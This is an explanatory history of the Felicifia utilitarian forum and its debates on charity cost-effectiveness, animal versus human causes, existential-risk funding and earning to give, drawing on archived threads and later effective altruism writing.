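# Felicifia's debates on causes, charities and careers, and their part in the origins of effective altruism

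## What was Felicifia, and why did its members compare charities?

Felicifia was an online forum for utilitarians, active from late 2006 to the mid-2010s. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Many members already accepted this view, or something close to it, and argued about how to act on it: which charities to fund, whether donors should prioritize animals or poor people, and what jobs to take. Some of them later helped build effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The movement got its name around 2011–2012.

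The name Felicifia comes from the "felicific calculus" of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. BLTC Research's *Hedonic Calculus* describes the method Bentham sketched in 1789 for adding up the pleasure and pain that an act produces. One considers how intense each pleasure or pain is, how long it lasts, how certain and how near in time it is, whether more of the same or its opposite will follow, and how many people it affects. One then does the same for the alternatives. Forum members usually made cruder calculations, in pounds per cure or dollars per year of healthy life, but they had recognisably the same aim as Bentham.

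Members did not all want to maximise the same thing. In *Utilitarianism/consequentialism*, a short guide for forum readers, Carey distinguished classical utilitarians, who want to improve well-being, from preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy people's preferences, and negative utilitarians, who want to reduce suffering. A donor's view can affect whether they rank a charity that extends lives above one that relieves pain.

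### Two sites with one name

Seth Baum, an American student, began Felicifia as a personal blog. *Timeline of Felicifia* dates the first post, which explained the name, to 3 September 2006. By December, according to *Timeline of effective altruism*, Baum had started a community site at Felicifia.com. Activity there had declined by August 2008, and Baum opened a discussion about what to do next. A member called Jinksy, whom *Timeline of Felicifia* identifies as Sasha Cooper, reviewed the options for new software, and Cooper and Ryan Carey launched a replacement that autumn. The timeline tentatively dates the launch to October, and archived profiles support this, since Carey's account dates from 5 October 2008 and Toby Ord's from 11 October. Baum's site became known as Old Felicifia, and the new forum was called simply Felicifia.

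In *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close*, Carey (2012) recalled having just started medical school when founding the forum, and having hardly known what utilitarianism meant a year or two before. Carey ran the forum with a member who posted as Arepo. James Evans gave technical help and David Pearce provided the servers. The forum was not hard to moderate, and Arepo could not remember a single flame war. Peter Hurford, a member at Denison University in the United States, took over as administrator in November 2012, as Carey (2012) announced in *New Administrator*.

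*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) lists active members who stayed involved in the later movement, including the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, as well as Carl Shulman, Pablo Stafforini, Brian Tomasik and Sam Bankman-Fried. Anthis, who found the forum as a teenager in rural Texas, was a member too. The list doesn't show how much each person took part, which varied widely. In the archive, Tomasik has 1,130 posts, Arepo 1,065, a member called DanielLC 703, Carey 682 and Ord eight. Ord's posts matter a good deal to this history, but other people wrote most of the everyday conversation.

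### What survives

Most of what can now be said about Felicifia depends on a copy of the 2008 forum that Louis Francini published in May 2020. EA Forum's *Felicifia*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, describes that archive as complete and the archive of Baum's older site as incomplete. Anthis dates the forum's disappearance from the web to 2018, though it seems to have stayed online intermittently, with faults, until shortly before Francini copied it. Tomasik maintains the archive of the older site. According to the abstract of his *History of Old Felicifia* (Tomasik, 2018), a restored copy from 2012 soon failed, and the present version, with simplified formatting, dates from 2018.

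The later forum could easily have been lost too. In February 2012, Tomasik pointed out in *Felicifia backups* (2012) that the Internet Archive had captured the site only six times in 2011 and not at all since July. Evans replied that a weekly database backup existed. Carey promised another, forgot, and made it in April after a reminder.

For a historian, the worst gap is the missing pages of Old Felicifia, because they cover the first two years. If an argument first appears in the surviving record in 2009, somebody may have made it in 2007 in a thread that nobody saved, so a historian can call it only the earliest surviving example. A good deal of discussion also took place outside the forum. When Tomasik (2009), in *Charities*, asked what an organisation could do with $15,000, nobody posted in the public thread for two weeks, though Tomasik reported plenty of discussion by private email.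 Many members later moved to Facebook, and Anthis regards much of their discussion there as lost.

Even a complete archive has to be read carefully, because names and text were changed later. The opening posts of that $15,000 thread now appear under Tomasik's name, but the replies address "Alan", and one quotes "Alan Dawrst", which was Tomasik's pen name. The Hoover Hog's *Worlds of Suffering* (2008), a long interview with Dawrst, already called the name a pen name, and the encyclopedia entry *Brian Tomasik* lists it as a former pseudonym. Administrators also edited posts. In a December 2008 thread, Arepo's recommendation of the charity evaluator GiveWell appears above a reply in which Ord praises it, and only a bracketed note shows that Arepo added the recommendation after reading Ord's reply.

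### From the drowning child to the price of a cure

An argument by the philosopher Peter Singer lay behind the forum's interest in charities. In his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that you must wade in, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer explained why with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies regardless of distance, so it implies that if a modest donation would save a child on another continent, keeping the money is as wrong as walking past the drowning child.

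One can reject this argument by holding that we owe more to the person in front of us, or by doubting that the donation saves anyone. Utilitarians mostly accept the moral principle, so they were left with the factual questions, particularly what a given sum of money buys.

Speaking to The Hoover Hog in October 2008 under the name Dawrst, Tomasik imagined fifteen children in the pond, then extended the example to the whole world, where people and animals are in trouble all the time. With one child, the only question is whether to help, but when there are far more victims than anyone can reach, money spent on one rescue can't be spent on another, so the price of each rescue matters morally. Tomasik thought people were bad at noticing this because preventing a thousand times as much suffering does not feel a thousand times as satisfying.

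Members compared charities by cost-effectiveness, the good achieved per unit of money. To compare a vaccine with an eye operation, they needed a common unit of good, and health economists had one in the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent, such as two years at half health. In the interview, Tomasik put the going value of a QALY in rich countries at about $60,000, while programmes in poor countries that could produce one for tens or hundreds of dollars went unfunded. At $100 per QALY, $60,000 would buy 600.

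Hardly anyone published such comparisons. In *Comparing charities 1*, DanielLC (2008) asked the forum for good charities to look into. Arepo included the American Institute of Philanthropy in a reply, but warned that it rated how efficiently a charity promoted its cause and ignored the worth of the cause, so that one category held campaigns both for and against gun control. Ord gave an example the next day. A top-rated charity on Charity Navigator, a similar site, could supply a blind person with a guide dog for each $50,000, while the Fred Hollows Foundation, which operates on cataracts, could cure someone of blindness for $53. Ord called the first charity less than one thousandth as efficient as the second. The prices differ by a factor of about 940, but a guide dog helps a blind person much less than a cure does, so the remark stands. Ord concluded that such ratings can only confirm that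 a charity is not stealing your money.

Ord also proposed that opposing campaigns, such as those on guns or abortion, should cancel out part of their budgets and give that money to a cause both sides approved of. Carey liked the idea but granted that rival campaigns do some good by drawing attention to an issue. Tomasik expected donors to desert any group that signed such a deal, which seems right.

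Members also disagreed about how to score causes. In August 2009 a member called EmbraceUnity proposed a scale that added together points for a cause's utility, attainability and obscurity. Arepo objected that attainability is a probability, so utility should be multiplied by it. With chances scored out of ten, adding ranks a project with utility 9 and a 0.2 chance of success above one with utility 5 and a 0.5 chance, by 11 to 10. Multiplying puts the second project ahead, by 2.5 to 1.8. Arepo's rule is the standard one of expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Arepo also saw no merit in obscurity itself, arguing that a donor should give to a famous charity with billions in the bank if it can still cure blindness for $20.

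### Toby Ord's million pounds

The fullest statement of the case on the forum was a long text by Ord, which Arepo (2009) posted on 6 April 2009 in *An even more ambitious pledge*. It was the written version of a talk for Giving What We Can, the society of donors that Ord was about to launch. It starts with a retort that Ord had often heard as an undergraduate: if you believe all that, why not give your money to people starving in Africa? Ord's friends meant this to show that the position was absurd, but Ord came to think it was a reasonable question.

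The Fred Hollows Foundation claimed to cure cataract blindness for £10 a person. Ord checked this against the foundation's annual reports, all of which were published and one of which gave the exact date of its millionth cure. He added up everything the foundation had received until then, adjusted for inflation, and got £24 million, or £24 per cure. He considered this estimate conservative because it spreads the cost of building clinics and lens factories over all the operations, while an additional operation doesn't require a new factory. He therefore used £24, although he was inclined to believe the foundation's figure.

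Based on British academic salary tables, Ord expected to earn an average of £40,000 a year between the ages of 30 and 65. Ord was then living happily on about £7,000 a year as a student, and decided that £10,000 would be enough. Having £10,000 after tax meant keeping £11,016 of the salary, which left about £29,000 a year to give away. Over 35 years, that would come to £1,015,000, enough to restore the sight of about 42,000 people at £24 each.

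Ord would give up restaurant meals and foreign holidays at once to save his own sight. If he refused the same sacrifice to save the sight of 42,000 strangers, he would be valuing himself at least 42,000 times as highly as any of them. Someone who rejects strict impartiality can still find that ratio hard to defend.

The calculation depends on two assumptions that Ord did not test. Dividing income by cures assumes that none of these patients would have had an operation without the foundation, and projecting the result over 35 years assumes that patients who are cheap to reach will not run out. If either assumption is wrong, the true price could be above £24, whereas the adjustment that Ord did discuss puts it below £24.

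The second half of the text moves from how much to give to where to give it. Ord used data from the World Bank and the World Health Organization to compare two vaccination programmes. Hepatitis B vaccination cost $23,000 per QALY, while a second opportunity for a measles vaccine cost $4 per QALY, a ratio of 5,750 to 1. When charities differ this much, the choice of charity matters far more than the size of the gift. Ord planned to give away nearly three quarters of a salary, about seven times the 10 per cent that the society would ask as a minimum. But a donor who gave only the minimum to the measles programme would do roughly 800 times as much good as one who gave Ord's share of the same salary to the hepatitis programme.

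### The replies, and the later standing of the figures

No one answered for three years, until Hurford revived the thread in July 2012 to ask where the text came from. Arepo thought it had been a Facebook note that Ord had since taken down, probably after finding better charities than Fred Hollows. Arepo also advised against treating the numbers "too reverently", because the cost of saving someone's sight when you are on the spot with everything you need differs from the cost of organising the whole operation. Arepo still used the guide-dog comparison to introduce people to the idea, because it moved them more than newer examples did.

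Another member, Hedonic Treader, argued that giving away all one's disposable income would not necessarily maximise utility. In this view, dinners out and works of art use up few scarce resources, so buying them mostly moves money to somebody else, who may need the job and will pay taxes. People who buy expensive gadgets early finance the cheap versions that later reach poor countries. Aid may also relieve governments of their responsibilities.

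The thread ends there without a rebuttal, but Ord's text contains part of one. The foundation employed local people in developing countries to make its lenses, so donations also create work, and for poorer workers. The argument about luxuries would succeed only if the side effects of a £24 dinner were worth about as much as a person's sight. Hedonic Treader's doubt about what charities really achieve is harder to dismiss, and it has held up better over time.

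*Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* reports that effective altruists have mostly stopped using the guide-dog comparison. It traces the comparison to a Giving What We Can page from 2011 or earlier, which equated the price of one dog with preventing 2,600 years of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, and it asks for older examples. Ord's forum post of December 2008 is one. Singer borrowed the comparison from Ord for a 2013 TED talk and later corrected it in a reply to *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*, where he regretted having spoken of "curing" blindness from trachoma, when the operation prevents it. Cataract surgery does restore sight, so Ord's 2009 wording was accurate, but his prices were less reliable. At a rough later figure of $1,000 for each case of severe visual impairment reversed, one guide dog would cost as much as about 40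 operations, whereas Ord's prices had implied more than 900.

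## How did members choose between poverty, animals and existential risk?

To choose between bed nets, campaigns for farm animals and research on preventing human extinction, members had to decide whose welfare counts. A donor comparing guide dogs with cataract operations does not face that question, because both help blind people. Even within poverty relief, members disagreed about how to act on a ranking of the options.

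### One charity or three?

In November 2012 GiveWell suggested that donors give 70 per cent of their money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets; 20 per cent to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households; and 10 per cent to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats people for parasitic worms. Hurford (2012) shared this suggestion on the forum in *GiveWell's New Top Charities (And Proposed Split!)*, and Arepo thought the split was weird. The economist Steven Landsburg had argued years earlier that donors who expect one charity to do more good than another should give all their donations to that charity.

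Suppose one charity cures a patient for $50 and another cures the same disease for $100. A donor with $1,000 can pay for 20 cures at the first charity, or for 15 by splitting the money equally. An investor diversifies to avoid ruin, but the donor's caution does nothing for the five patients who go without a cure. Splitting makes sense only for a donor rich enough to change the prices, which a donor with $1,000 almost never is. If the first charity's cost per cure will rise to $110 after another $2 million, a donor with $5 million should give it $2 million and give the rest to the second charity.

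GiveWell accepted all this, and in the passages that Hurford quoted it rejected diversification as a way of reducing risk and took giving 100 per cent to the best charity as the default. But its followers together behaved like one donor with a few million dollars. Funding several charities would give GiveWell better access to each and let it learn more from their progress. An extra dollar might also do less for a charity that had already received a lot, since the first large gifts help a charity gain prominence and experiment. GiveWell therefore asked donors who wanted to support its work to divide their own gifts as they would like the whole community to divide its money.

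Pat, a member in Alaska, suggested another reason to split donations: a charity with no hope of first place will be more open with GiveWell if second place also brings in money. DanielLC doubted that three charities could be so close. The arguments justify sending some money to the runners-up, but individual donors don't have to copy the ratio. If 70 of every 100 donors gave only to the first charity, 20 only to the second and 10 only to the third, the overall split would be the same. Arepo expected something like this if donors applied their own values to GiveWell's findings and each picked one charity. In 2022 GiveWell dropped GiveDirectly and SCI from its top charities and kept the Against Malaria Foundation.

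GiveWell offered little to donors who thought their money might do more good for chickens. In the forum thread *GiveWell survey* (2010), Daniel Dorado, a lawyer in Madrid, said he disliked the organisation for worrying only about humans, while Tomasik regretted the omission but thought GiveWell did a great job within its limits. That December, GiveWell (2010) published a blog post whose author found factory farming very disturbing. But the author did not value animals equally to humans, "not even close", and could not give them money that might go to global health, so better evidence about animal charities might not have changed the author's mind.

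### Does saving people harm animals?

Jesper Östman joined the forum on 26 October 2009 and that day raised the possibility, in *The poor meat eater problem* (Östman 2009), that a charity that makes poor people healthier and richer may increase the demand for meat. That promotes factory farming, which causes animals more suffering than pleasure. If the added suffering exceeds what the people gain, the charity does harm overall. The EA Forum's reference entry *Meat-eating problem* credits the thread with what appears to be the first explicit statement of this worry.

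Most of the argument is empirical, but the last step depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts against a person's life, and members disagreed widely about that. Some of them looked for aid that would not raise meat consumption. In WeAreNow's thread *Utilitarian careers?*, a high-school student asked whether aid should go to Buddhist and vegetarian countries for this reason. According to newspaper figures that a member posted, annual meat consumption per person rose from 3.8 to 52.4 kilograms in China between 1961 and 2002, but only from 3.7 to 5.2 in India.

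In *Why people give to developing-world charities* (Pat, 2012), a member called utilitymonster gave the most developed reply. Utilitymonster argued that a healthier person trades with others, who trade with still others, so the benefit of helping one human grows with the economy for a very long time. Factory farming will probably end much sooner, so its harms will stop growing. Will MacAskill later made the same reply with illustrative numbers. If saving a life is worth N to the person saved, the extra meat might do harm of 10N, but faster technological progress might be worth 1,000N. The argument depends on the 1,000N figure, for which MacAskill had no measurement.

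Pat saw a gap in the argument from growth. GiveWell had chosen bed nets for their effect on health, and nobody had shown that they were a good way to promote growth, or that growth would make people much happier. Pat was perhaps 10,000 times as rich as Socrates but not 10,000 times as happy. Utilitymonster could point to a trial in which deworming raised schoolchildren's later earnings, which supports the step from health to higher incomes but not the rest of the argument. Tomasik answered that concern for animals compounds too, because new vegetarians donate and persuade others. Tomasik added that humanity would advance whether or not donors prevented malaria, but that people might never come to care about wild animals unless somebody worked on it. This is a good reply to the argument from growth if the attitudes that today's campaigns spread last long enough to matter.

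Later attempts to measure the problem have not settled it. Bogosian (2015), in *Quantifying the impact of economic growth on meat*, started from a finding that people in African countries eat 1.66 kilograms more meat a year, roughly the meat on one chicken, for each additional $1,000 of income per head. According to the EA Forum, the result was that another $1,000 a year for a fairly poor person might cause between one and 190 days of animal suffering. Bogosian revised the numbers in *kbog did an oopsie new meat eater problem numbers* (2019) and ended up agnostic about the direct effects of growth, except that lifting people out of serious poverty still seemed good, since an extra dollar helps the poorest people most.

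Grilo (2024) revived the argument in *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants*, which applied it to GiveWell's own record. Some readers took the conclusion as a reason to distrust the reasoning behind it. One commenter pointed out that a utilitarian can't avoid the conclusion just by caring about preferences instead of pleasure, since factory farming frustrates animals' preferences too. Ben Millwood had made a more useful point that August, arguing in *How do you deal with the "meat eater" problem* (2024) that when someone gives to a poverty charity, by far the biggest harm to animals is that the money did not go to an animal charity. A donor who gives animals that much weight would already prefer animal charities, so the side effects of bed nets hardly matter to the choice.

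### The price of a vegetarian

That comparison requires a cost estimate, and the available ones were shaky. Tomasik calculated that leaflets from Vegan Outreach, an American advocacy group, could prevent a year of suffering on factory farms for between $0.02 and $3.65. Kaufman (2011), in *Estimating Charity Effectiveness*, thought the estimated cost of persuading someone to become vegetarian with leaflets looked too optimistic. In April 2013 he added that one should not expect even 1 per cent of people to make a large change because of a leaflet. Pat had suggested on the forum that Vegan Outreach print a different web address in each of its pamphlets and count the visits. This would have cheaply tested which pamphlet people read, but would not have shown whether they changed their diet.

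Hurford made a fuller comparison while planning donations for December 2012. An advocacy campaign had spent $5,000 on Facebook advertisements that led to a video of factory farms, and 32 people told a survey that they had become vegetarian. By extrapolating to people who had not answered, and adding friends and relatives, Hurford estimated as many as 4,828 new vegetarians. Each would stay vegetarian for 4.7 years and spare 7.8 land animals a year. On these figures, sparing one animal a year on a factory farm cost between $0.03 and $4. Bed nets cost about $83 per year of healthy human life.

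Hurford weighted human and animal years equally, divided the animals' advantage by 25 because GiveWell's evidence was better, and concluded that Vegan Outreach was between 83 and 333,333 per cent better than the Against Malaria Foundation. Both ends of the range are wrong. At $4 the advantage is about 21 to one, and dividing that by 25 gives 0.83, which makes Vegan Outreach slightly worse than bed nets. At $0.03 Vegan Outreach should be about 111 times as good, rather than more than 3,000 times. The corrected figures therefore don't settle which charity was better, even for someone who weighted animals equally, and Hurford said the factor of 25 was a complete guess. Hurford planned to give $567.15 to GiveWell's three charities, to honour a pledge to fight poverty, and another $267.15 to Vegan Outreach.

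Evaluators of animal charities still have to decide how to weigh suffering. In a discussion of *Announcing ACE's 2025 Charity Recommendations*, Animal Charity Evaluators said that academic estimates of the badness of different levels of pain were orders of magnitude lower than estimates from surveys of animal advocates and effective altruists. It gave the academic estimates a weight of 45 per cent and the surveys 55 per cent.

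### Long odds and near-certain benefits

In 2009, Tomasik asked the forum what an organisation could do with $15,000. He then leaned towards research at the Singularity Institute (SIAI), the AI-risk organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, and the institute wanted such machines to be friendly to people. Tomasik conceded that a singularity might be highly improbable, that SIAI would probably have a minuscule influence on it, and that friendly AI might be unachievable. But he argued that humans might one day affect many orders of magnitude more sentient beings than will ever live on Earth. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of helping 10²⁰ beings would help 100 billion in expectation.

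Tomasik also doubted that an AI friendly to humans would spare animals. If its makers admired wild nature, or gave animals little thought, it might spread wildlife through the universe, including animals that would suffer by starving or being eaten. A donor with this worry might do better to promote concern for animals than to support AI research. Tomasik still favoured SIAI at the time, partly because many of its members leaned towards consequentialism and partly because a donor could arrange research on a particular question. By July 2012, in Pat's thread, Tomasik preferred the leafleting charities Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, mainly in the hope that concern for animals would shape the far future. Tomasik was also no longer sure whether SIAI reduced or increased suffering.

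Arepo had already objected in *Utilitarian careers?*, where Tomasik admitted to a bias towards causes like SIAI. Arepo was "strongly biased against them", because none of them had shown why it was likely to achieve anything. Arepo argued that poverty charities and SIAI might each raise or lower existential risk, but that poverty charities also brought a large and more or less guaranteed benefit in the short to medium term. A sure benefit does not by itself beat a long shot with a higher expected value. Arepo's argument is stronger if a donor cannot tell whether either charity makes extinction more or less likely, because the possible effects on extinction then cancel out and the sure benefit decides. But even a slight reason to think that SIAI lowers the risk would make the enormous stakes count again.

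By June 2012 Arepo was willing to argue with enormous stakes too. In Pat's thread, Arepo imagined ten billion future people with ten hedons, or units of pleasure, each. A 1 per cent chance of saving them all is worth a billion hedons. Arepo reckoned that a 1 per cent chance of making them ten times as happy, if they survived anyway, was worth about the same. But a billion hedons is the value of a 1 per cent chance of doubling their happiness, and a tenfold rise would be worth about nine times as much. The correction helps Arepo's case, but Arepo still assumed that economic aid could affect the whole future as easily as research on extinction could, and nobody on the thread had evidence for that. Arepo thought the burden of proof lay with the risk organisations, which had to show that they reduced existential risk better than anyone else.

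### Denkenberger's spreadsheet

David Denkenberger, an engineer who posted as Recumbent, had tried to quantify such claims the year before. In *Cost-effectiveness of charities including existential risks* (2011), Denkenberger described a seven-year search for the most important cause. Denkenberger ranked climate change first until global poverty turned out to be about a hundred times as cost-effective from a human point of view. Existential risk then seemed more cost-effective than either. On 21 September, Denkenberger shared a spreadsheet and invited members to change its assumptions.

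For disasters with little direct evidence, the spreadsheet assumed that the value of another dollar was proportional to D/E, where D is the expected damage and E is the effort already going into the problem. This fits a problem where each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. If two disasters have equal expected damage, but one attracts $1 million a year and the other $100 million, a dollar does 100 times as much good on the neglected one. Users could also choose D/√E, which reduces the advantage to ten times. Denkenberger found that this choice changed the results by only a couple of orders of magnitude, which was trivial compared with the differences in D.

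Those differences came from the number of minds that might exist in the future. Denkenberger estimated that the energy that supports one human mind could support about 10¹⁶ computer minds, and assumed a 10 per cent chance that civilisation would build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's output. Even on cautious assumptions, the expected number of future minds was at least 10³⁰. Work on the singularity therefore ranked near the top, along with preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts, runaway nanomachines and physics experiments that might destroy the Earth. Assuming a 1 per cent chance of a bad singularity, work on it scored about 20 orders of magnitude higher than any other cause outside the asteroid and physics categories.

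A member called rehoot asked how the spreadsheet would treat a one-in-a-million risk that the world would end in 1,000 years. Denkenberger had set a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, which was a 5 per cent real return on investment minus 3 per cent for economic growth. At that rate, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for 1/1.02¹⁰⁰⁰ of its value, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which Denkenberger rounded to 10⁻⁹. Multiplying by the one-in-a-million probability gives 10⁻¹⁵. With 10³² future minds at stake, the expected loss is 10²⁶ minds without discounting and 10¹⁷ with it, which is still more than ten million times the number of people then alive.

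The example discounts the date of the catastrophe but not the lives that would have followed, as if all 10³² minds lived in the year it struck. If they were spread evenly over a billion years, a 2 per cent discount rate would leave the equivalent of only 50 years' worth of them, and the expected loss would drop to roughly 12 billion. Discounting can therefore reduce the expected loss much more than Denkenberger's sum suggests. Denkenberger's separate calculation for utilitarians did not discount at all, and most utilitarians would agree, since they count people's welfare equally whenever they live. When someone remarked that people do in practice prefer the present, Tomasik replied that people also favour their relatives and inject heroin.

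Rehoot's main complaint was that many of the inputs looked arbitrary, so Rehoot proposed giving a high, medium and low estimate for each, with sources. Denkenberger liked the idea and could trace the probability of a physics disaster, one in 50 million, to a book by the astronomer Martin Rees. But many people thought the scenarios impossible, so their low estimate would be zero, which Denkenberger did not find helpful. An expected value doesn't depend on the lowest estimate anyway. Giving the whole picture a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right reduces a lead of 20 orders of magnitude by only three. The lead survives nearly any ordinary doubt because it rests on the huge number of future minds, which was the input members were least able to check.

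Östman questioned whether survival was the right goal. Denkenberger had argued that even negative utilitarians should protect humanity if some civilisation was going to colonise the galaxy and ours would cause less suffering than most. Östman replied that making a future without suffering more likely might still be better than making any human future more likely. Denkenberger agreed, and explained that the spreadsheet's "positive singularity" meant one free of suffering. Separating good futures from bad ones would be more accurate, but would make the probabilities even harder to assign.

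Tomasik doubted that humans would cause less suffering than most alternatives. He thought humans inflict less suffering on each other than wild animals endure in nature, but are also more likely to create new wild animals and simulated minds, or to torture each other in wars. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might need no sentient minds at all, and Tomasik thought this could be the better outcome for wild animals. Denkenberger was astonished that anyone would call human survival bad. He hoped that a friendly AI would redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffered, and he wanted to persuade groups like SIAI to build AI that was friendly to all sentient beings. Tomasik supported this vision but thought machines were vastly more likely to simply destroy the animals.

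Members also tried to compare animals with humans numerically. Denkenberger weighted suffering by brain mass and estimated that insects' total was about a tenth of humanity's. Tomasik multiplied the number of neurons in an ant by 10¹⁸ insects and got 2,500 times as many neurons as in all human brains. Both methods sound reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of about 25,000.

Denkenberger also assumed, almost in passing, that civilisation would be much safer once humans had self-sustaining colonies beyond the Earth, so "we really only have to worry about this century". More recent critics of longtermism, the view that the far future should largely guide what we do now, have concentrated on this assumption. Suppose instead that the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five in all, counting this one. Lowering this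 century's risk by one in a million then adds five millionths of a century, or 50,000 lives if ten billion people live in each century. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that bed nets could save a life for about $5,000. At that price, the reduction in risk would be worth up to $250 million. It might still be a bargain, but a donor would have to find out what it costs.

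## Why did members advise earning money in order to give it away?

Members who disagreed about which cause to support could still agree on a well-paid career, because money can go to any cause. They developed the case for such a career mostly in *Utilitarian careers?*, a thread of 139 posts. Jacy Anthis, posting as WeAreNow, started it by asking what a high-school student with no special strengths should do in life. Anthis later dated the thread to January 2010, which would put the first post on the 31st, the day WeAreNow joined. The archived posts are undated, but two people who wrote near the end joined in November 2012, so the discussion lasted almost three years.

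Arepo replied first and recommended an essay by Tomasik, which reached the counter-intuitive conclusion that utilitarians should earn as much as they can and donate as much as their "base desires" allow. Members called this professional philanthropy. In August 2012 Jeff Kaufman complained that the name was confusing, and Tomasik proposed "earning to give", according to a later version of the essay on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering.

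### From expensive shoes to low-paid jobs

Tomasik wrote in the thread that the essay came from applying Singer's drowning-child argument more broadly. He argued that if it is wrong to buy expensive shoes because the money could have gone to charity, then it is also wrong, other things being equal, to take a job that pays less than you could earn. Turning down an extra $30,000 a year deprives charities of as much money as spending $30,000 a year on luxuries. Tomasik thought Singer had said less about turning down income because people have stronger intuitions about actions than about failures to act.

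Pablo Stafforini pointed out that a utilitarian has to give away most of their wealth and also arrange their whole life so as to have more to give. The philosopher Peter Unger had made an exception for people already established in a field, who he said should look for the best-paid work within it. That exception didn't cover students, so members thought the argument for earning to give mattered most for the young. Stafforini regretted that he hadn't thought about it early enough to go into banking, and had made "the mistake of becoming a philosopher".

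Tomasik had first noticed the value of a high salary while selling pizza for an anti-hunger club at school. Five students could raise about $100 in an hour, but after counting the time they spent planning, setting up and cleaning, Tomasik put the return at perhaps $10 per student-hour. One student's father earned $50 to $100 an hour, so he could have given the club the same amount by donating an hour or two's pay. The later essay has different figures, $150 for five to seven hours of work, or $21 to $30 an hour, against about $100 for the father. In both versions, the father earned more per hour than the students raised. The students couldn't decide how he spent his money, but someone who chooses a lucrative career in order to give can decide how to use both their time and their earnings.

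Tomasik acknowledged that the economic argument was not new. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, had described an old puzzle about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen, when an extra hour of legal work would pay someone else to serve soup for five hours.

### Givers, influencers and researchers

Utilitymonster sorted promising careers into three groups. People could get rich and donate, for example by working in finance or as entrepreneurs. They could take jobs with influence, such as teaching ethics or advising the World Health Organization. Or they could do research, for instance on neglected tropical diseases or at GiveWell.

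utilitymonster compared giving with influence by asking whether the influencers a donor could fund would outnumber the donors an influencer could recruit. If a donor's salary pays for two full-time campaigners, and a campaigner persuades only one person to become such a donor, giving is better. Research would come first only if you could do it better than anyone a donor could hire or an influencer could persuade. On a hunch, utilitymonster advised trying to get rich, preferably after a degree with plenty of mathematics. A financier might meet fewer people than a professor, but those people would have more money to give.

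Anthis later summarised the advice as professional philanthropy, direct service and movement-building. This summary replaces research with direct service, although utilitymonster had counted work for a big aid organisation as a job with influence. It is closer to WeAreNow's own reply in the thread, which listed monetary power, influential power and the direct power of managing a non-profit.

Carey, then a medical student, preferred influencing others. Carey argued that anyone who persuades two people to do their best as utilitarians will improve the world twice as much as by serving those in need directly. Tomasik agreed that society undervalues spreading ideas, but noted that a donor might pay others to do it. Carey's estimate is also too high if the two people would have become utilitarians anyway.

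Ruairi, a student in Ireland who wanted scientists to find out whether invertebrates suffer, could become either a neuroscience professor on perhaps €100,000 a year or a banker on €232,000. If each lived on €30,000, the professor could donate €70,000 and the banker €202,000. Banking would be better if the extra €132,000 a year paid for more of this research than Ruairi would do as a professor supervising several doctoral students. Ruairi doubted that the money would pay several neuroscientists. Tomasik replied that both salaries were optimistic, that graduate students cost less, and that a donor could probably find at least one scientist who would take up the subject for a grant, though perhaps with less passion. Tomasik could not say which career was better. The figures leave out income tax, which would take more from the banker.

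### What if the job makes you miserable?

Arepo thought the advice to go into finance was overstated, because the value of a career has to be multiplied by the chance that you will be interested enough to succeed in it, and people who enjoy their work may also give away a larger share of their pay. Stafforini replied that salaries probably vary more between careers than people's ability to stay motivated does, but wanted data to confirm this. Stafforini underrated the problem, since an unhappy banker who resigns after a year earns the high salary only for that year. Tomasik admitted to having "chickened out" of investment banking because of the 16-hour days, and took a software job instead.

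In another thread, *I'm simply not cut out for it*, LunarLeo (2011) gave up a career plan for fear of being "miserable and therefore failing to succeed". LunarLeo planned to work in developing countries and then lecture on effective aid, believing that persuading people was a better use of their talents than making money.

Arepo also worried that utilitarianism was hard enough to sell to newcomers without telling them that it required long hours in a job they might dislike. Stafforini had been assuming an audience of convinced utilitarians, and granted that utilitarianism might not be the best moral code to teach the public. Stafforini also suggested that committed utilitarians might sometimes do more good by believing in something else, and that the truth should be kept from them too.

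Ruairi raised a different objection, that a highly paid banker helps keep up a culture of paying bankers ridiculous amounts. Carey answered that utilitarians want to relieve the suffering of the poor and have no objection in principle to bankers being rich. Utilitymonster added that the system is hard to change, and that time spent on poverty or animal suffering would do more good. Neither asked whether the bank's work itself harmed anyone. Pat came closer to that question after reading two memoirs by former investment bankers, who thought the banks charged more than their services were worth, but Pat was concerned about whether such high salaries would last.

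Members agreed more easily on the order in which to try careers. Arepo noted that moving from a lucrative career to a less lucrative one is much easier than the reverse, and Tomasik advised starting with the lucrative one for that reason. That flexibility also lets donors change their minds about donating. Gedusa, an 18-year-old philosophy student who wanted to fund work on existential risk, preferred careers in which pay rises quickly, partly because of the possibility of becoming more selfish later. Tomasik mentioned donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and can pay out only to charities. These funds commit the money already in them to charity, but not the donor's future earnings.

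### The founder's $5.8 million

Gedusa asked which careers had the most variable incomes, then explained that the question was really about the highest median. Tomasik asked whether Gedusa meant the median, which is the income of the person in the middle when people are ranked by income, or the mean, which is total income divided by the number of people. The two differ greatly for start-up founders. Pat reported that founders of companies backed by venture capital receive $5.8 million on average, but that three-quarters of them receive nothing. The median founder therefore receives nothing, and the other quarter must average $23.2 million.

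A utilitarian donor should mostly care about the mean, because charities that receive $23.2 million from one founder and nothing from three others have as much to spend as if all four had given $5.8 million. The founders may see it differently, because the first $30,000 of income keeps a person housed and fed, while the tenth million does much less for them.

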